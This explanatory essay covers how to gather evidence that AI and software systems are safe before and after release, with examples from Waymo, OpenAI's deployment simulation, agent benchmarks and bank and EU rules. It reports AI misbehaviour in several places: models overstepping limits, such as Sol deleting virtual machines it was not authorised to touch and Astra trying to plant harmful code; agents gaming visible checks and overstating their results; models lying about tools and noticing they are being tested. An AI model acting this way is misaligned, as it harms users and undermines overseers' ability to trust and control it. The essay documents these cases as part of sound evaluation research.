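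Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If the software then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is:

t / (t + s)

The formula averages the chance of survival over all possible failure rates, giving more weight to rates that better fit the failure-free record. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another 1,000 is only 50%. Raising that chance to 99% would require 99,000 failure-free hours.

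Someone with good independent reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and little from the record. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including a careful development process and mathematical proof, and concluded that none could justify confidence at these extreme levels. A proof, for instance, shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

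Popular chatbots accumulate use quickly. At 500 million conversations a week, ChatGPT would reach three billion in six weeks. Its record is still weak, mainly because failures are hard to recognise and OpenAI keeps changing the model.

### "Proven in use" and Ariane 5

Safety engineers accept past use as evidence only under strict conditions. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a component that meets them "proven in use". Its main requirements, in simplified form, are:

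- The new conditions of use are the same as the old ones or sufficiently close.
- The uses are independent with respect to whatever might cause a failure.
- Users had an effective way to detect and report failures, and periods when they didn't are left out of the count.
- The component has not changed, or its maker has shown that the changes don't matter.

Most language-model products would fail the last requirement.

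The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 shows why the first requirement matters. On June 4, 1996, the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One calculation stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format that could hold no number above 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached that limit during the part of the flight when the calculation ran, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster and exceeded it. The active guidance unit shut down. The backup, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

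The inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions (1996) found that the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the guidance unit with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. When investigators ran such a simulation after the accident, it reproduced the failure. Running it before launch would have revealed a fault that more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have.

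### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo has one of the best records of use of any AI system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 82% fewer.

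A fair comparison requires several adjustments. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on the same types of road in the same counties, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate of injury crashes to 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

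Outside researchers reached a similar result by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation in control. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records of human ones.

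| | Waymo's own analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The rates differ because the two analyses count crashes differently. For example, Waymo includes every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. The analyses agree closely on the size of the difference, which is good evidence that Waymo's choice of method didn't create it.

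Part of the reduction in injuries arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. But Waymo also had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, which empty cars can't explain. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a careful, sober person.

The data are much weaker on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below 0.06 per million miles, but the human rate was only about 0.022. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

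By the same arithmetic, a short trial can establish little. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that makers of light driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before they can apply for deployment. Even without a crash, 50,000 miles would show only that the crash rate was below 60 per million miles, which is about 15 times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the IIHS study. Besides the test miles, California asks for a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

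Waymo says it tests each new software version against set criteria to decide whether it is safe enough to release, then uses its crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked. It doesn't claim that the record shows a new version is safe enough to release. Its published comparison combines every version to date, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. The average could therefore stay good for a while even if a new version were bad.

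### Barred from the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes what led to the order. Waymo paused freeway rides in May because of trouble with construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen earlier incursions into them. It later resumed the rides, but on November 5 three of its cars entered a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

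Waymo said there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt. After the order, it also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars running on ordinary streets.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says its cars have driven only limited miles. It also counts only crashes, so a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted. A regulator that waited for the crash figures to get worse would not act until a car had hit somebody, perhaps a road worker.

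Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, had argued in July for judging driverless cars on data from millions of miles. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". That is sensible advice about city streets, where the data exist. On freeways, though, the regulator was responding to repeated failures of one kind that earlier fixes had not stopped. Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is a much narrower question than whether they crash less than people do.

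Lin and colleagues describe the general mistake as treating data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it had been collected to compare systems. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over or the software gave up control. The department said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but some readers treated them as a ranking. A company could report few disengagements because it tested on quiet suburban roads or because its drivers were slow to intervene.

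To prevent such misreadings, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the claim first and then what the data must contain to support it. The contract specifies:

- which outcome represents the ability in question;
- how many opportunities there were for that outcome to occur;
- which places and conditions the claim covers;
- how events get into the data;
- who controls the data and chooses the comparison.

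Waymo's record meets most of these terms for injury crashes on streets in the cities it covers. It fails the first and third for construction zones on freeways. The fifth is a problem even on city streets, because only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. It publishes those figures voluntarily, along with a list of crashes that researchers can check against federal reports. Its competitors don't publish usable mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current data system isn't good enough for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

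### Products that have left the record

Waymo's results are not typical of every driverless car that companies have put on public roads. In 2018, a development vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. Someone who looked only at the services still running would overestimate how well such ventures turn out, an error known as survivorship bias.

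Suppose companies launch 20 products, of which ten are sound and ten have a serious fault. Within a year, they withdraw eight of the faulty ones, so two of the 12 products still on sale, or 17%, are faulty. The risk for a product launched yesterday is still 50%, because it has not been through a year in which most faulty products are withdrawn. Someone who judged it by the 12 still on sale might put the risk at 17%.

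Lasting a year on the market is real evidence that the 12 surviving products are sound. All the sound products survived and only 20% of the faulty ones did, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 5. That ratio depends on people noticing the faults. If the faults were so well hidden that companies withdrew only one of the ten faulty products, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and survival would be very weak evidence of soundness.

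### Failures that nobody reports

Researchers in a few fields have looked for failures independently to measure how many go unreported. Waymo uses the estimate of unreported road crashes from Blincoe and colleagues (2023). *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, compared harm found by reviewing patients' records with what staff had reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies that had estimated how many side effects doctors and others failed to report.

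| Failure | Reporting system | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Road crashes with an injury, United States | Police reports | 32% |
| Harm to older and disabled patients in American hospitals | Hospitals' own incident systems | 86% |
| Side effects of drugs | Voluntary reports | 94% (median of 37 studies) |

Hospital staff are trained to watch for harm and have a system for reporting it, but most of the harm still went unreported, often because staff had not thought of it as something to report. Chatbot users have no such training, and many have no way to tell that an answer was wrong. If AI failures are as under-reported as side effects, there are about 16 unreported failures for each one on record. Nobody has measured the share of failures that get reported for AI products in general, and it must vary enormously, since a fatal crash involving a driverless car is far more likely to make the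 news than a slightly wrong answer about a tax form.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 AI failures documented in public sources such as court records and companies' own accounts. Bajaj classified 53% as "silent", meaning they came to light only through an audit, complaint or manual review, typically weeks or months later. In one example, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The failure is public because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won. Other customers may have received the same advice and given up when the airline refused to pay.

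The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 53%, since the 36 can't include failures that nobody discovered. But the sample is small and comes from cases that attracted attention, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. Bajaj also distinguishes failures that the company could detect by monitoring existing signals from failures that no available signal could reveal. More monitoring helps with the first kind, but the second requires a new source of information, such as an expert who checks the answers independently.

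Incident databases depend on press coverage, but comparing two of them can give a rough estimate of how many incidents they miss. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database contains 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If its 40 incidents are also 20% of the total, there were about 200, of which 112 are in neither database. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method works only if the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will share more incidents than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

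An AI system can also look worse than it is when human failures go unrecorded. Drivers leave about a third of their injury crashes unreported, while Waymo must report all of its own, so an uncorrected comparison favours the human drivers. The same could happen in an office that logs every mistake its software makes but none that its staff make.

A company can estimate how many failures its record misses by checking a random sample of uses. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 12 serious failures, and users complained about only three of them, then about a quarter of serious failures lead to a complaint. The company can then estimate the total number of serious failures by multiplying the complaints about them by roughly four. Twelve failures are too few for a precise figure, but even a rough multiplier is better than assuming that users report every failure.

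## Tests that can predict behaviour after release

Checking a random sample of conversations reveals failures only after customers have run into them. To find failures earlier, a developer needs tests that predict how the system will behave in use. The developer can check whether a test does this by using it to make a forecast before release and then comparing the forecast with what happens.

Customers' conversations after release could disprove a forecast such as "Fewer than five refund answers in 1,000 will be wrong in the first month." A benchmark score of 92% is not a forecast of this kind, because nothing that happens to a customer could contradict it. The forecast should rest on data that the candidate system did not shape, since otherwise the reasoning is circular. The person who judges the result should be free to refuse the release.

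Developers should also fix the test's settings in advance. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates a score, just as choosing the best of many variants does. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much the model reasons before answering. A customer who uses a cheaper setting may also get worse answers than the score suggests.

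### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which gives a new model real messages that people sent to an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
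2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that another language model will use to grade replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model by the same instructions and compare the rates with the forecast.

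Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a train time, the search tool failed, and the current model admitted this. When tested on the same conversation, the candidate model invents a departure time. The grader counts this as lying about a tool, and the user never sees the reply. The candidate didn't influence which messages people sent, so it can't do well merely because it shaped the data.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the method with a test OpenAI already used in launch decisions, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave. For nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, they checked whether each test had correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

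| Change in the actual rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 right | 7 of 13 right |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 right | 9 of 14 right |
| All | 20 of 27 right | 16 of 27 right |

Simulation did much better on the large changes, which matter most. Three of the other test's six errors on these changes concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremist content, so the test predicted no change each time.

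Before release, a developer can't know which changes will turn out to be large, only which ones the simulation forecasts to be large. By the paper's published figures, 12 of the 27 forecasts were for a change by a factor of 1.5 or more, and 10 of those 12 had the right direction. That is lower than 12 out of 13, but closer to what a developer could expect when deciding on a release.

### Where the forecasts failed

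Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7, though some errors were far larger. The next table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

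| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

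In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as OpenAI forecast, which works out to 3,520 cases in ten million replies instead of 170. All three of the bad forecasts in the table were below GPT-5.2's rate for the same fault, while the actual rates were above it. A developer relying on the forecasts would therefore have expected improvement in faults that were becoming more common.

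Across all 20 kinds of behaviour the researchers tracked, simulation did not beat the guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20, but its average score was slightly worse. A forecast scored worse the lower the probability it had assigned to the actual count.

The timing also weakens the result. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any member looked at the outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. But these forecasts came too late to inform the release, and the March forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over either the challenging prompts or the old rates. To its credit, the team published all of this, along with two corrections that made its method look worse.

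### What a predecessor's record is worth

These results give some support to judging a new version by the last one. GPT-5.2's record was about as good a forecast overall as an elaborate simulation, and nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

The other 11 changed by more, though, and nothing in the record showed which ones they would be. Anyone who relied on it would have expected 65 lies about tools in every 100,000 replies, but there were 207. A record also can't reveal faults that the old model never had, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated the GPT-5.1 release and found that their automatic search would have caught this fault beforehand. That is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

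User requests change less from one model version to the next than the model's answers do. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use as well as on GPT-5.2's. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated service and the real one. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A previous model's record is therefore more useful as a source of test questions than as a guarantee of how the next model will behave.

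Recorded user messages can go out of date when a product gains a new ability. For example, messages to a chatbot that only answers questions are a poor test of an agent that can spend the user's money. A company with no earlier product has no conversations to replay. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need people who try to provoke rare and dangerous failures.

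### Can the model tell?

Replaying real messages makes it harder for a model to distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as one or the other, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those simulated this way as tests. It classed at least 98.9% of conventional tests correctly.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. It gives that model a copy of the code and records of earlier responses to help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported such a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by the earlier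 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well because it noticed the test, although a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

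Ordinary office tasks also give a model few strong incentives to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that were very hard to solve legitimately. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to plant harmful code in other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the challenge might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. Replaying staff members' tasks would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

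### Who makes the forecast and who can act on it

OpenAI forecasts the behaviour of its own models, grades them with its own models and decides what to do about the results. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it later changed its simulation too much to check those estimates fairly against what happened. Since nobody can check the estimates, they are no better than a benchmark score.

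A simulation of coding work inside the company predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously overreach more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of how staff used the model in real work then found a similar increase. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

OpenAI released Sol, noting that the rates were still low and that people should supervise its work as a coding agent. That may have been reasonable if the model was useful enough. But even an accurate forecast doesn't restrain a developer unless it has said beforehand what rate would stop the release.

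Outsiders can run a rougher version of the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, recorded with consent from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

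In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger prediction errors for the faults most connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work in which those faults occur.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model did the grading, and they acknowledge it might have been "marking its own homework". Using a different grader barely changed the ranking, but that grader was also an OpenAI model. An outside tester could easily fix this by using graders from several companies and having people check a sample of the grades.

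### Cases the developer has not seen

A company that has no earlier conversations to replay can still hide some test cases from whoever builds the system. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes when AI agents do engineering work. Experts recruited by the company Mercor wrote 26 tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft and speeding up a database. The agents could use one set of cases while they worked, but their final score came from a hidden set. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers scored the finished work on both sets with the same formula.

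The 14 models scored an average of 18 points out of 100 higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. Part of this gap arose because two tasks deliberately used hidden cases from different machines or regions. Without those tasks, the gap was 12 points. One in seven software attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up a small version of the Python programming language, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs every program.

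The agents overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points. In half the runs, they named a risk that their work would not generalise, but they were just as overconfident as in the other runs. In one experiment, the researchers gave agents another hour and told some of them to check every change against the provided cases. Those agents did no better than the others, probably because rechecking the same cases can't reveal what the cases leave out.

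The provided cases were much better for choosing between versions than for predicting how well a version would work. They ranked the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden cases did. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose scores on the two sets differed by 35 points and which would have risen from eighth place to fifth. A buyer can therefore learn something from a developer's own comparison of two versions, even while doubting both scores.

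Mercor kept only tasks that leading models found hard, so the same 18-point drop can't be assumed for every product. Hidden test cases also have to resemble real use, so records that one hospital holds back can't show whether a system will work in another.

### Shadow running

Shadow running means feeding a candidate live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. It detects faults that stored data can hide, such as missing fields, slow responses and a sudden change in who applies. It also shows where the candidate disagrees with the system in use. Suppose a lender runs a new credit score in the shadow of its old one for 10,000 applicants:

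| | New score would accept | New score would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Old score accepts | 6,000 | 500 |
| Old score refuses | 500 | 3,000 |

A year later, the lender knows who repaid among the 6,500 people it accepted. If 12% of the 500 it would have refused under the new score have defaulted, compared with 4% of the other 6,000, the new score correctly identified those 500 as riskier. The lender still has no repayment data on the 500 people it refused but would have accepted under the new score.

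Shadow running suits credit scoring best, since the lender can wait for repayments while no loan depends on the candidate model. It is less useful for recommenders because users can't click on suggestions they never see. With a chatbot, staff can grade the unsent replies, but they can't learn how the customer would have responded. An agent in shadow mode must not be able to send emails or change files, so its tool calls need simulated responses.

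### Small randomised approvals

A lender can fill the gap in the table by lending to a random 100 of the 500 applicants whom only the new score would accept. If eight of them default, the estimated rate is 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. That result would make a very high default rate unlikely, but it would not prove that these applicants are safer than the 500 whom the new score would refuse, who defaulted at a rate of 12%. The lender would need to make more loans to settle that question.

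The lender can reduce the cost of random approvals by limiting them to cases where the two scores disagree, since the choice of score affects only those cases. But these approvals provide no evidence about the 3,000 people whom both scores refuse. To learn its overall accuracy, the lender also needs to approve some of those people at random or use an estimation method such as Bayesian evaluation.

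Checking a sample of rejected cases suits systems that accept some cases and turn others away. A recommender can do something similar by filling a few slots with randomly chosen items and recording the chance of each being shown. Most chatbots answer everyone, so they have no rejected group to sample, but a company that uses a language model to screen job applicants could interview a few of those the model rejected.

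### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company gives the new system to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This detects common faults in real use while limiting the number of people they can harm. OpenAI at first restricted access to Astra even among its own staff, and used monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. The announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* then described a public release "in phases".

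Releasing in phases is a test only if some result would stop the next phase, and the company should choose that result beforehand. Once a launch is under way, it is easy to explain away bad signs, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Suppose a company can tolerate one serious failure in 10,000 conversations. It gives the new version 10,000 conversations, checks them all and stops if it finds four or more failures. The chance of stopping depends on the true rate:

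| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance that the rollout stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 5 | 73% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 10 | 99% |

The company should also state in the rule when it will look at the results. A team that tests for a difference five times as the data come in, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding one when none exists. It can lower that chance by setting a stricter threshold for each look.

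Staged rollout suits chatbots and other language-model products best, because many of their faults appear within days if someone reads the conversations. It also works for recommenders, though slow changes in what users and publishers do won't show up in a few days. For a credit score, the early stages can reveal a strange approval rate or a technical fault, but defaults may take a year to appear.

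### Lasting holdout groups

A company can measure slower effects by keeping a small random group on the old system, or on none, for months after everyone else has switched. The results from this holdout group arrive after the launch decision, so they also avoid the winner's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate a system's effect when it was chosen for its good test results.

With ten million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. If 60% of them return each month, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, so the company could reliably detect a change of half a percentage point. The company would miss rare harms and effects that also reach the holdout group, such as changes in what publishers write. Habits formed under the old recommender can persist, so a company that wants to measure the effect of having any recommender should draw its holdout from new users.

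Holdouts are most useful for recommender systems, which affect many people slightly over a long time. A lender can keep scoring a random share of applicants the old way until their loans mature. For a chatbot, a holdout means paying to run an old model, and it becomes hard to justify if the new version is clearly safer. A company should decide in advance when a difference in safety would lead it to end the holdout.

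### An evidence plan for one product

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 100,000 refund conversations a month. Staff checked a random sample and found that 1% contained a seriously wrong answer, meaning one that misstates a passenger's rights or would cost somebody more than $50. A vendor offers a new version and says it is much better.

The airline puts the head of its complaints department in charge of the decision. This person's department has to deal with the mistakes, and their pay doesn't depend on the launch. Before any testing, they approve this plan:

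| Stage | What happens | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases | The new version answers 2,000 recent messages that the vendor has never seen | More than 10 seriously wrong answers |
| Shadow running, two weeks | It drafts replies to live messages, but customers get the old version's replies | It fails to find the right booking in more than 1% of conversations |
| Staged rollout, one month | A random 5% of customers get the new version, and staff check 2,000 of its conversations | More than 10 seriously wrong answers, or one disclosure of another passenger's details |
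| Wider release with a holdout, six months | 95% of customers get the new version and 5% keep the old one | Significantly more upheld complaints per conversation than in the holdout |

The limit of ten wrong answers separates a much better version from one that is no better. A version that is wrong 0.25% of the time would have about a 99% chance of passing the hidden cases, while one that is wrong 1% of the time, like the present chatbot, would have about a 1% chance. Checking 2,000 answers at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If the version fails, the vendor can try again with a changed version, but the airline tests it on new messages.

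Suppose the new version gets seven of the 2,000 hidden cases wrong. The airline writes down its forecast, an error rate of 0.35%, before the staged rollout begins. During the rollout, staff grade conversations from both versions without knowing which is which. If the forecast is right, there is about a 10% chance of finding more than ten errors and stopping needlessly. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of stopping is about 99%. If staff found 20 errors, the airline would also learn that its hidden cases were a poor guide, and it should find out why before using them again.

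The holdout is meant to catch problems that staff don't recognise as errors when they read a conversation. It will contain about 30,000 conversations over six months. If two in 1,000 normally lead to an upheld complaint, the airline can expect about 60 complaints from the holdout, enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter or more. If the vendor changes the model during those months, the airline starts again with new hidden cases.

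The plan can't rule out a rare and expensive mistake. Even if none of the 2,000 checked conversations contains a promise to refund thousands of dollars, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such promises at 0.15%, or 150 a month. The airline therefore has a member of staff approve any refund above $200, however well the chatbot does in the tests.

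## What regulators and companies require before release

The airline in the last example gave one person the power to refuse a release and decided in advance what evidence that person would need. Few laws do this, and most let the developer or the buyer judge the evidence and leave public officials to step in after release.

### Bank models in the United States

American bank supervisors wrote one of the most detailed accounts of what validation should involve. The Federal Reserve issued it in 2011 as SR 11-7, and the FDIC (2024) published the same text for the banks it supervises. Under this guidance, validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in the result. They should have the authority to challenge the developers, and a bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix.

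Validators examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened, a comparison called outcomes analysis. One form of it, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a credit score predicts that 3% of 10,000 new borrowers will default. If that rate is right, chance alone would usually put the number of defaults between about 267 and 333, so 380 would be a reason to investigate.

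Back-testing can't identify refused applicants who would have repaid. Under the 2011 text, however, banks should analyse overrides, cases where staff go against the model. When staff approve people with failing scores, the repayments provide some evidence about refused applicants, although staff will have picked the most promising ones.

For a vendor's model, the bank should obtain test results and a statement of the model's limitations, then check how the model performs on the bank's own customers. The guidance does not list use by other banks as evidence, though it gives common methods some credit by recommending that a model's design have support from published research and "sound industry practice". It also warns that agreement with another model can create false comfort, and that users may think a model is low-risk merely because its results have favoured the bank.

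In April 2026, the agencies replaced this text with looser guidance.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence" |
| Severe faults | The bank should reject the model | The bank considers adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Vendor models | Bank checks them on its own outcomes | Bank or an outsider validates them, with continued outcomes analysis |

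The Federal Reserve mentions the widespread use of vendor products only as a challenge for validation, so adoption by others still doesn't count as evidence. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. According to KPMG (2026), they will do so only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

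One argument for the change is that a yearly review of every minor model takes time that validators could spend on the important ones. But an outsider can now infer less from a bank's statement that it follows supervisors' guidance on validation.

### Credit scores under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must manage its risks, document it, arrange for human oversight and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The test data must be sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs.

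The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the system before release. The provider checks its quality controls and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, as do many products, such as certain medical devices, that already needed one under other EU laws.

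A bank that uses a credit score must also assess the score's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This avoids repeated work, but it can also lead to every bank relying on someone else's check.

National authorities can demand documents, test a system and order its withdrawal. They do this after the system is on the market, so the provider alone decides whether to release it.

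None of these duties yet applies to credit scores. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), describes an amendment that postponed the duties until December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to write the technical standards that providers will use to show compliance.

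The Act also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin from the high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old score that would not meet the new requirements, while a competitor with a better new score would have to document and test it. There are practical reasons not to make every lender revalidate its systems on the same day, but the exemption depends on when a system entered use, which doesn't show whether the system works.

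### General-purpose models and large platforms

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose language models. Every provider must prepare technical documents and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

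A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release, and to use independent outside evaluators unless they qualify for an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

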